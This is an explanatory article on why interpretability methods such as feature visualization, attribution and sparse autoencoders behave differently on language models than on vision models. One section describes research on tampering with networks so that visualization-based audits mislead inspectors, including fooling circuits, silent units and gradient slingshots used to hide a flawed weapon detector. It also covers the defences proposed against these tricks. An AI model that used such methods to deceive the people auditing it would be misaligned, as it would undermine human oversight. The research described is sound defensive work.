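# What breaks when interpretability methods move from vision models to language models

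## Pixels, tokens and the four methods

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are right. Engineers do not write the network's rules, and nothing in the finished network labels what any of the numbers is for. Researchers developed many of the methods for interpreting these numbers on networks that classify photographs, and later applied them to language models, the networks behind chatbots, with mixed results.

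Only some of the failures of interpretability methods on language models happen because text is discrete, though that is the usual explanation. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) gives it as the reason one of the best-known image methods had not worked on language models. Several of the other failures already affected image models, and a few have to do with context, or with the fact that a language model writes whole passages while an image classifier picks one label.

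### Activations, units and gradients

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new list on. The numbers in these lists are the activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A unit is any single quantity among the activations that someone tries to interpret. It can be a neuron (one entry of a list), a channel (in image networks, one detector repeated at every position of the picture) or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons). *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, treats both neurons and their combinations as vectors in an activation space that has one axis per neuron.

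Single neurons often make poor units of analysis. One neuron in GoogLeNet responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Thompson and colleagues describe one in Pythia-12B that responds most strongly to phrases like "for example" and more weakly to many other prompts. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, summarise the common explanation, superposition, in which a network seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap, and a single neuron takes part in several features.

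The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input gives, for each number in the input, how fast the activation would rise if that number increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates, even for a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 numbers. The rates hold only near the input in question, so a method that relies on them needs an input that can be changed slightly.

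### What a small step means

Strictly speaking, a digital image is discrete as well. A greyscale pixel has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible values, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets out, and a colour pixel with three such channels has about 16 million. Storage at this precision discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, a point that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes. But the levels have an order. Grey level 120 lies between 119 and 121 and looks almost the same as both. An optimiser can therefore treat pixels as real numbers, take steps of any size and round at the end, and the rounding shifts each value by half a level at most. The picture after a small step is nearly the same picture. (The network's response to it need not be nearly the same. Adversarial examples are images with changes too slight for people to notice that nevertheless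 flip the label.)

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges two neighbouring symbols into a new one, adding one entry to the vocabulary each time. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Each token has an index number, but tokens with neighbouring numbers, such as 5,000 and 5,001, need not be similar in meaning.

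Vocabularies vary widely in size. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) puts Google's PaLM at 256,000 entries and its later Gemma family at 262,000, while the model ByT5 has 256, one for each possible byte. ByT5 therefore has as many values per position as a grey pixel, but moving to the next value is still not a small change. Lowering the first byte of "cat" by one, for example, gives "bat". Text is discrete in the sense that matters here because its values have no meaningful order, regardless of how many there are.

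The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers, in a matrix with one row per token. In the smallest model of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the matrix has 256,128 rows of 2,304 numbers each, or 590 million numbers, more than a fifth of the whole model. Everything after the lookup is continuous, and the gradient with respect to an embedding exists just as it does for a pixel. Converting a vector back into a token is difficult because the tokens are 256,128 isolated points in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and a point between two of them usually doesn't correspond to any token.

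One can always move an embedding that falls between tokens to the nearest token, but this is a large change compared with rounding a pixel. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work in which an optimised embedding lost much of its effect on the unit once the nearest real token replaced it. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tested small shifts to the embeddings of real texts across six tasks. The shifts could change the model's continuous representations substantially, yet the nearest token at each position was always the original one.

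Optimising over tokens would be easier if their embeddings lay on a smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether they do in four open models. They counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of a token and measured how the count grows with distance. On a smooth surface of dimension *d*, the count grows roughly as the distance to the power *d*, which is a straight line of slope *d* on logarithmic axes. In all four models, they found tokens where the slope changes significantly, and the local dimension varies a great deal from place to place. The test cannot exclude a smooth surface with very sharp bends, but that would be hardly easier for an optimiser to follow.

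A small edit to a text can also change its meaning greatly. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) points out that inserting one token, "not", can negate a whole sentence. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) distinguishes two problems with text: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, and an optimiser cannot directly compute a gradient with respect to a discrete input.

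The second problem has a partial workaround. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's index and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives the same row as looking up the token, but the multiplication has a gradient, unlike the lookup. If $g$ is the gradient at the embedding, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the current token and a candidate, then $(w_j - w_i) \cdot g$ estimates how much the activation would change if the candidate replaced the current token. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate is an extrapolation, because the swap jumps to a different embedding and the gradient is reliable only near the current one. Cardoso and colleagues found the estimates noisy.

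Even a noisy guide is useful because the search is so large. With a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 256,000, a single swap has 2.56 million combinations of position and token, and checking any one of them for certain requires running the model. There are 256,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>54</sup>, possible ten-token prompts.

Optimisation can handle a very large search space when it can move in small steps. The number of possible 224 by 224 colour images has more than 360,000 digits, but optimisation still works on them because each gradient step adjusts all 150,528 values at once, by little enough that the gradient stays roughly accurate. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so an optimiser has to guess a swap and test it.

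### The four methods

Feature visualization synthesises an input that excites a chosen unit as much as possible. On images, it starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels a little in that direction and repeats. This requires an input that can be changed in small steps and a result that a person can judge by eye, for example by recognising fur or a wheel in the finished picture. Thompson and colleagues prefer to call the same procedure "dreaming" when it is used on text, because a synthesised prompt isn't visual.

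To find maximally activating examples, researchers run the network over a large dataset and keep the items that activate a unit most strongly. This requires no synthesis or gradients, so the procedure works unchanged on text. However, images are quicker to judge. A viewer can see at a glance what a page of photographs has in common, whereas passages of text have to be read, and what they share may be a comma or a topic. With both images and text, the shared property may only accompany what activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* gives this as a reason to synthesise inputs as well as collect them.

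Attribution scores each part of one input by its contribution to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these scores relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. Its method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

For an image network, a black image is a natural baseline because it is a valid input that people would regard as having no signal. For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses an all-zero embedding, though it acknowledges that this corresponds to no valid input. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the limit of unimportance.

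An image classifier also has one obvious output to explain, the score of its top label. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a translation system, they had to compute a separate attribution for every output token. In their example, the German "und" was attributed mostly to the English "and". By the same procedure, a 500-token answer would need 500 attributions.

Dictionary learning is a way to try to undo superposition. It usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is meant to respond to one concept, whereas a neuron responds to several. SAEs work on activations, which are real numbers whatever the model's input, so training one doesn't require small changes to the input or a baseline. People still have to use examples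 to work out what each latent stands for, which they can do partly by sight when the examples are images.

SAEs also moved from language models to vision models, the opposite direction from the other three methods. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *Prisma* that current methods for training SAEs on vision models are adapted from those for language models.

### Architecture is a separate difference

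Comparisons between vision and language models often change both the type of input and the architecture. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, whose units process small neighbourhoods of the picture using the same weights at every position. Today's language models are transformers, in which a position can draw on distant parts of the sequence through a mechanism called attention. If a method works on GoogLeNet and fails on a language model, the cause may be the tokens, the transformer, or both.

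The vision transformer makes it possible to separate the two. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as in the title, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and feeds the resulting sequence of vectors to a standard transformer, as if they were word embeddings.

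Researchers often call these patches tokens, but they don't come from a fixed vocabulary. A slightly brighter patch gives a slightly different vector, and both are valid inputs. This is true for patches of any size, including single pixels. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, gave a plain transformer every pixel as a separate sequence item and got strong results in classification and image generation.

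Some text models are convolutional, including a question classifier to which Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method. Image models can also have discrete inputs. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) studies visual tokenizers, which turn a picture into symbols from a fixed set before a model processes it.

| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous input | GoogLeNet on photographs | Vision transformer on patches |
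| Discrete input | Question classifier on words | Language model on tokens; image model with a visual tokenizer |

Some recent models process both images and text in one network. The 12-billion-parameter model in the same family as Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* uses a light linear layer to map raw image patches directly into its word-embedding space. The same transformer therefore receives text vectors from a fixed list of 262,000 and image vectors that can vary freely.

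Comparing the vision transformer with the language model in the right-hand column better isolates the effect of discrete input, but the two also differ in training. Joseph and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict the next token, while vision models typically learn by contrasting examples or through other unsupervised objectives.

Vision transformers are not always easier to interpret than language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that their features are often hard to put into words, that an image has many more patches than the short prompts in typical language studies have tokens, and that there is frequently no well-defined task to explain. Moving circuit-tracing methods from language to images is also difficult. These methods look for circuits, the sets of connections responsible for a particular behaviour. According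 to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), researchers had developed the connection-based versions only on language models, and applying them to images is not straightforward because the input is so different. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the continuity of images, which lack the ready-made discrete anchors that words provide. This makes it harder to match a unit to a concept and to check the match.

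## Synthesising an image for a unit, and how far to trust it

Feature visualization suits images better than text, but it works on images only with added constraints, because gradient ascent on raw pixels alone gives useless pictures. A fair comparison with text should use this constrained method and take into account the doubts about what its pictures show.

### The procedure and its constraints

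The first step is to choose a single neuron, a whole channel or the score of an output class to maximise. For classes, *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from the raw score, the logit, than from the probability that the network computes from all the logits. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which reveals little about the class itself. Starting from random noise, the optimiser then replaces the picture $x$ with $x + \epsilon \nabla f(x)$ a few hundred times, where $f$ is the chosen activation and $\epsilon$ is a small step size.

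Without further constraints, the loop ends in noise and fine repeating patterns. The unit responds strongly to these images, but people can't recognise anything in them, making them the image counterpart of gibberish text. They seem closely related to adversarial examples. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip or merge neighbouring pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

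Most of the noise is high-frequency, meaning it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. A frequency penalty either penalises these changes directly or blurs the picture slightly at every step. It also weakens real edges, which are high-frequency too. Jitter shifts the picture by a few pixels before each step, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. The optimisation then stops favouring patterns that excite the unit only in one exact alignment, but still keeps features such as an eye or a wheel.

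The optimiser can also work in Fourier coordinates, which describe an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones for smooth shading to fine ones for detail. Rescaling the waves to equal energy and optimising in these coordinates does not move the maxima, but it changes which of them the optimiser is likely to reach. Combined with jitter and similar transformations, this became the standard version, and later studies use it as their baseline and call it the Fourier method.

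The strongest constraint is a generative prior, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The optimiser searches only among this generator's outputs, so the results look most like photographs, but it is hard to know which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. Milder constraints carry some of the same risk. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that hand-designed ones may introduce their own biases.

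Even a clean picture shows only one of the things that excite a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, optimising a single picture produced eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit was responding to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to excite the unit.

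### Vision transformers and later methods

The recipe needs changes for vision transformers, although their input is just as continuous as GoogLeNet's. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, jittered the picture, shifted its colours and added random noise. This gave clear pictures for units in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. They confirmed the result on 38 models with a wide range of designs. The method failed for the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to compute how much each patch draws on the others. It produced high-frequency patterns for these that looked much the same in early and deep layers.

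Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from crowding. In ViT-B16, the model they studied most, keys, queries and values have 768 entries per patch and the feed-forward layer has 3,072, so each entry of a key would have to help represent more concepts. Whether or not they are right, language models also have keys, queries and values. If feature visualization fails on those in a language model, discrete tokens need not be the cause.

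The Fourier method also produces images with too much high-frequency energy when used on large recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to visualize all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer and found that, on average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Adding more transformations did not help. The problem did not occur with older networks such as VGG.

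Their remedy, MACO, relies on the fact that each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes every magnitude $r$ at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a picture. Because $r$ never changes, fine noise cannot build up beyond the level of an average photograph. Phase was chosen because people in experiments recognised objects mainly by phase and much less by magnitude.

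Fel and colleagues then ran the pictures made for a vision transformer through six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures were assigned to the intended class, against 25% to 62% of the Fourier method's. They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a unit more. MACO's pictures helped people more than the Fourier method's, which were not significantly better than no picture. Overall, people found the vision transformer harder to predict than either of two convolutional networks.

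Less natural pictures can excite a unit more. Removing MACO's random crops and added noise raised the target activation from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less realistic. Fel and colleagues also caution that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of photographs to reveal a spurious feature. MACO's constraint on magnitudes can also be too tight. When *Feature Accentuation* (2024) started from a photograph instead of noise and fixed the magnitudes at that photograph's own values, MACO's results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast.

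Instead of maximising the activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises a picture until its activations in a few chosen layers have the same distribution, channel by channel, as those of a set of reference images, such as photographs of one class. A repeated pattern produces too many high values in some channel, so the optimiser removes it unless the reference images have it too. The table gives the results for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. It shows how often the network itself put a picture in the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, did the same.

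| Pictures | Intended class, according to the network | Intended class, according to CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier method | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | not applicable | 64.8% |

The Fourier method and MACO both maximise the score of the intended class, yet for most of their pictures the network scored some other class higher. These results for MACO are much worse than the earlier ones, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Fel and colleagues made pictures 512 pixels across, Görgün and colleagues made them 224 pixels across, and the two groups evaluated them with different classifiers. For a unit inside the network, VITAL uses the patches of training images that excite the unit most as references, so its pictures are less independent of the dataset than those of the older methods.

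The older methods are still used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons behind a prediction. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises images in Fourier space for the latents of an SAE trained on a convolutional network.

### Networks built to mislead

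A recognisable picture can still misrepresent the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They found two ways to do this with the standard method.

Their fooling circuit joins six units, A to F, at the end of Inception-V1, which is another name for GoogLeNet. D is an existing unit that responds to donuts, and F is an existing unit that responds to feathers. E is an added classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Its task is easy, because the optimisation starts from noise and never comes near a photograph, and it was right for 99.49% of the images in a held-out test. With $k$ a constant larger than any activation of D or F, the other three units compute

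$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, E is 1. This pushes B to zero and leaves C equal to F, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and B equals D, and following the gradient produces an image of a donut. Anyone who relied on that image would think A detects donuts, when in photographs it detects feathers.

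Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each class displayed the picture of a different class. Top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's first choice is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The classifier's occasional mistakes caused this small loss. They also made a unit display the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that had a fixed image built in.

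Silent units achieve the same result without a classifier. They work because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In ResNet-50, another convolutional network, Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each unit's output, computed by a filter that mixes the unit's own filter with an unrelated pattern. A threshold keeps the term at zero for every natural image. The term switches on only when the optimiser drives the activation above the natural range, and it then dominates the gradient. The synthesised images for all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples have a narrower gap between natural and synthetic activations, but the manipulation still worked on one of them, where it reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

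Both constructions require someone to alter the model. Geirhos and colleagues concede that such an attack may rarely be plausible and that a known trick is easy to detect. They also note that D and F keep their true pictures, so the circuit misleads only someone who looks at A. The constructions prove that a picture can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. Whether this happens in networks nobody has tampered with is an empirical question.

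### Comparing visualizations with photographs layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that a good visualization of a cat should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. They used units in the last layer, where it is clear what each unit stands for, and made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between two images' activations, which measures whether the same units are relatively high or low for both. They rescaled this correlation so that, on average, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

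In roughly the first two thirds of the network, visualizations had similarity scores close to 0 with photographs of their own class. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were no closer to a synthetic cat than to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

To check whether any unusual image would do badly on this test, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baselines with two other sets of photographs, one containing only objects outside the network's training classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed a visualization and a photograph. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, although synthetic images may be much further from the training data than any photograph.

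Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The differences in early layers are weak evidence for this, since a picture can show the right object with the wrong fine texture. The differences in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because units there are supposed to respond to object parts. However, the experiment covers only one network and the 2017 method, and the authors expect that other networks might give different results. VITAL would probably do better, partly because it optimises a quantity closely related to what the test measures. A picture could also pass the test and still be wrong. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, the picture for a grass detector might be a realistic cow on grass, and it would pass.

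### What a maximum leaves open

Better optimisation cannot remove the underlying limitation, which Geirhos and colleagues state as a theorem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations and assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, so that it yields the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict the activation on a new input.

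Two functions of a single number between 0 and 1 are enough to show the difficulty:

- $f_1(x)$ stays at 0 until $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and then rises in a straight line to 1.
- $f_2(x)$ rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and then stays there.

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so they can have the same visualization, but they differ at every point in between. (The flat stretches create ties for the minimum and maximum, but a very slight slope removes them and barely changes the gap.) At $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction there is off by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for one of them. The functions differ even in whether the activation there is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

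The theorem generalises this. For any unit and any way of reading its visualization, some unit with the same visualization has a largest prediction error of at least half the range between its minimum and maximum. Always guessing the midpoint, without looking at the pictures, is never off by more than half the range. The result holds for neural networks in general, and also when the function is known to only rise or only fall. Prediction is guaranteed to work only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

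Geirhos and colleagues prove this for images in $[0,1]^d$, which have $d$ values between 0 and 1. The argument also holds for a finite set of inputs, such as all prompts of a given length, though this extension is an inference and not part of their proof. If a unit reads a single token from a vocabulary of 256,000, a perfect search might find that its highest activation is 1 and its lowest is 0. The other 255,998 tokens might all have an activation of 0.01, or all 0.99. The search results would be the same, so any prediction they gave for another token would be off by at least 0.49 in one of the two cases. A large enough network can reproduce either set of values. The limitation therefore doesn't depend on pixels being continuous, and it would remain even with a perfect optimiser for text.

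However, the theorem describes the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often training produces units like $f_1$ and $f_2$. In experiments, people predict activations from synthetic images better than chance, but less well than from natural ones. This is compatible with the theorem because a person's guesses can happen to suit some units, but nobody knows a reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

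The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues compared human prediction scores with how sharply the gradient turned during optimisation. Units with straighter paths were somewhat easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36), but only when turning was measured over just the first few steps. Another measure of straightness, over the whole path, showed no relationship. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

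They consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network and coming up with hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They recommend always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples.

### Later manipulations and defences

Adding units changes a network's architecture, which an inspector could detect. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by adjusting only existing weights. Their attack relies on the optimiser starting from a predictable kind of noise. They retrain the network so that the unit's gradient points towards a chosen target image throughout the region between that noise and the target. The training objective also keeps activations on real images close to their original values.

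The attack gave the picture for a ResNet-50's wolf spider class the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, while the model's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. It also worked on vision transformers. In a mock audit, Bareeva and colleagues used it to hide a flaw in a weapon detector that false labels had taught to classify assault rifles as harmless. The rifle feature still separated rifles perfectly from other images, but its picture now resembled a penguin. In tests on small classifiers, wider networks generally reproduced the target image better and lost less accuracy, which suggests that larger models are easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that the attack also works against MACO.

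Their proposed defence is to look at the natural images that activate the unit most, because the attack is designed to keep those the same. Of the test images in the rifle feature's top 100 before or after the attack, 84% were in both sets, and none of the top 100 afterwards showed a penguin. For the spider unit the overlap was 56%, and the top image after the attack showed a Dalmatian, but the other leading images still fitted the original class.

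Attackers can change the natural images too. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that retraining can replace a channel's top images while leaving its synthetic picture unchanged. Either attack would make the top images and the synthetic picture disagree, so comparing them would reveal it. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced ProxPulse, a method that changes both. It raises a channel's activation throughout a small neighbourhood around chosen photographs, so that both the dataset search and the optimiser arrive at images in that neighbourhood. In the convolutional network AlexNet, the attack gave most channels of the targeted layer the same top images and the same synthetic picture. Comparing a channel's top natural images with its synthetic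 picture would presumably miss this attack.

Bareeva and colleagues object that ProxPulse preserves the network's accuracy without explicitly preserving its internal activations. The attack may therefore have changed what the channels do, in which case the new pictures would be partly correct. In one attacked layer of AlexNet, the order in which images excited a channel stayed fairly similar, which is some evidence against a complete change. Nanfack and colleagues take it as a sign that the channel's behaviour had changed only slightly. If so, an auditor would probably learn more from images across the channel's whole range of activation than from the few that activate it most.

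## Searching for a text that excites a unit

The most direct way to apply the image procedure to a language model is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings, which are real-valued. This raises a unit's activation, often far above what any real text achieves. To get a text, researchers then have to convert the optimised vectors back into tokens, which can lose most of that activation. Later methods search among real tokens instead, and if they use the gradient, they use it only to suggest which tokens to try.

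A toy unit shows most of the difficulties. Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers, that the unit multiplies them, $f(x, y) = xy$, and that the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| B | (0.2, 1.5) | 0.30 |
| C | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.08 |

The search starts at A and ought to find C.

### Optimising embeddings and rounding

The simplest method changes the embedding freely and replaces it with the nearest token at the end. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes this as perhaps the most straightforward way to interpret a continuous prompt.

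Many units have a threshold below which they output zero. If the toy unit has a threshold of 1.1, it outputs $xy - 1.1$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. An optimiser that reaches the free point (1.2, 1.2) gets an activation of 1.44 − 1.1 = 0.34. Rounding to the nearest token, C, reduces the activation to zero because C's product of 1.08 is just below the threshold. C is the best token in the vocabulary, but only points between or beyond the tokens excite this unit.

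Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried the method on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. Half of the model predicted the next word, and the other half predicted what the described scene looks like. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word's embedding, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. After each embedding was rounded to the nearest word, the resulting texts excited the units less than the best passages found by simply searching the captions.

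A larger experiment used BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised a one-word input for each of 924 neurons. Each input could be any weighted combination of the 30,522 vocabulary entries, with weights of any size. Because the input was a single word, they could run the whole vocabulary through the model and find out for certain which word excited each neuron most.

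On average, the free vector produced an activation of 42.5 and the best word produced 1.28, about 3% as much. Length does not explain the difference, because the free vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word embeddings. A poor search does not explain it either, because the best word is known exactly. Rounding the free vector to the nearest word adds another error, since for 99.7% of the neurons that word was not the one that excited the neuron most.

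Even the nearest word was also not very similar, with an average similarity of 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit" in BERT's embeddings. For one neuron in the last layer, the three nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting".

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but they concede that their optimised vectors may be adversarial, like the noise that image optimisation produces without constraints. This seems a serious possibility because they used no constraints in this experiment either, so part of the failure may have nothing to do with tokens. Penalising noise can fix the problem for images, since every step of the optimisation still produces a valid picture. A penalty can also pull a text vector towards the embeddings of real words, but the vector must still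 match one of them exactly.

The method did better with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the 250 neurons that the word excited most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised an input to excite all 250 together. In 67% of cases, the word nearest to the optimised vector was the original word. This never happened with groups of 10. Choosing neurons by their response to a word and then recovering that word is somewhat circular, as they acknowledge, but it shows that the optimiser can end up near a real word when the target constrains the input enough.

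*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares searching over whole token sequences with optimising free embeddings. The goal was to find 20 tokens that, when added to a prompt, push the model's activations towards a target associated with replying in German. When the study replaced the tokens with 20 free embeddings and optimised these for 150 gradient steps, Gemma 2 2B replied in German to 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B to 28. The study describes this as near perfect compared with its search over tokens and concludes that the discrete search is a limitation. The result doesn't show whether the search missed a good 20-token text or no such text exists, because free embeddings can reach activations that tokens cannot. Free embeddings can also overshoot, and at twice the target strength Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on only 21 prompts and often returned nothing.

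One fix is to round during the optimisation as well as at the end. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) moves the embedding to the nearest token after every step and adds random noise that shrinks over time. The noise helps the embedding escape tokens it would otherwise keep returning to.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) keeps a continuous version of the prompt as well as one made of tokens. At each step, it rounds the continuous vector to the nearest token, computes the gradient at that token and applies it to the continuous vector. Small steps can then add up until the vector is closer to a different token. In the toy example without the threshold, the gradient at A is (0.2, 1). With a step size of 0.3, the vector moves from (1, 0.2) to (1.06, 0.5), which is still nearest to A, and then to (1.12, 0.8), which is nearest to C, the best token.

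With the threshold, the unit is off at A, so the gradient there is zero and the vector never moves. An optimiser can avoid this by maximising the unit's value before the threshold. The prompts that the method finds in real models tend not to be fluent, and *BayesPrompt* (2026) notes that this is still a problem.

### Mixing tokens and sharpening the mixture

The optimiser can be restricted to weighted mixtures of real tokens, with each mixture gradually forced to become a single token. Poerner and colleagues compared several versions of this idea. If $\mathbf{M}$ is the embedding matrix and $\mathbf{X}$ holds one row of weights for each position, the input to the model is $\mathbf{XM}$. If every row is one-hot, the input is ordinary text. If the weights are unconstrained, some become very large or negative, and the input no longer resembles anything from training. A softmax makes the weights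 in each row positive and makes them sum to one, but the best mixture may still spread its weight over many tokens.

The version that worked uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. For each position, it takes the softmax weights $\mathbf{p}$, adds random noise $\mathbf{g}$ to their logarithms and divides by a temperature $\tau$ before applying the softmax again:

$$\mathbf{p}' = \text{softmax}\left[\frac{\log \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{g}}{\tau}\right]$$

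Without the noise, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 don't change at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the first rises to about 0.994. The optimiser starts at a high temperature, where it can try broad mixtures, and slowly lowers the temperature until each position has nearly all its weight on one token. The noise gives every token a chance of being selected in proportion to its weight, so the token with the highest weight isn't selected every time.

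This was the only method Poerner and colleagues tried that beat searching the captions. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best five words from the captions were "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, while the optimised words were "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. (The misspelling is in the model's vocabulary.) The optimised text is ungrammatical, but it suggests that the neuron responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, which the caption text did not show.

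The same method was unreliable on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten corpus sentences that excited a neuron most and let the optimiser change some or all of the words. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. In many others, the final sentence excited the neuron less than the starting sentence, sometimes even when only one word could change.

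They traced one failure to the falling temperature. In their example, the word "hands" excited the neuron most, but it had little weight in the early mixture. As the temperature fell, the optimiser dropped it and was left with three word fragments to choose from, none of which excited the neuron much. The same can happen with the toy unit. An equal blend of A and B is the point (0.6, 0.85), with an activation of 0.51, although A alone gives 0.20 and B alone 0.30. An optimiser that moves towards this blend eventually has to choose A or B, and by then it may have discarded C.

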